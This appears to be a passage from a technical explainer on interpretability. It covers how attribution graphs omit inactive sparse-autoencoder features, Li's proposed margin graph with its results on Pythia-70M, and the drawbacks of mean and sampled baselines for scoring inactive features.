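An attribution graph shows, for a particular prompt, how features in one layer influence features in later layers and the output. *circuit-tracer*, a public tool for drawing such graphs, computes the direct effects of non-zero features, so it leaves out inactive features.

Inactive features can be essential to the explanation. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent "can't answer". Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph omits them by default. The researchers who traced this circuit in 2025 acknowledge the problem. They found the missing features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active in at least one of the two. A researcher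 can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but must first suspect that it matters, and there are tens of millions to choose from.

The same researchers suggest looking for features that would switch on if a single active one were ablated. Li measured this sort of change in five pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

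Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and the scores are 9, 5.2 and 4.9. The third feature is inactive. If zeroing a feature in the previous layer raises the third feature's score by 0.4, the third feature replaces the second. Its activation rises from 0 to 5.3, and the second feature's falls from 5.2 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts no change in either.

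Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, then selects the active ones again. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

However, the margin graph was worse at predicting the model's output. In Li's test on choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, features entering and leaving the selection implied a larger change than the model made. Part of the jump therefore comes from the autoencoder's rule of keeping a fixed number of features. In an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, strengths grow smoothly from zero, and features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, compared with 73% to 84% for features that entered or left the selection under the fixed-number rule. How much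 an inactive feature seems to matter therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder encodes inactivity.

### Thousands of small scores

A mean baseline allows inactive features to receive non-zero scores, but nearly all of them do. If an autoencoder keeps 16 of 32,768 features, the other 32,752 are inactive, and each one with a non-zero average and a non-zero slope gets a score. If these scores were only 0.001 each and had the same sign, they would add up to almost 33, far more than the 2.4 for the lack of sarcasm. An explanation that lists only the highest scores would leave out most of this total.

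The baseline is also a state that the autoencoder never produces. Setting every feature to its average switches on thousands of features at low strength, while a real token activates only 16. The baseline can even give a single feature a value it never takes. The sarcasm feature, for example, is set to 0.8, but in real reviews it is either 0 or 8.

Drawing whole sets of feature values from real texts, as expected gradients does with photographs, makes each baseline a state that occurs. But a program needs many draws to score a rarely active feature that is inactive in the text being explained, because the feature will also be inactive in most draws, and those contribute zero. A user can instead use a single well-chosen contrasting text, such as a sarcastic version of a sincere review, but has to think of sarcasm first. Only features that differ between the two reviews can get a score, and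 if each has 16 active features per token, at most 32 features per token can differ.
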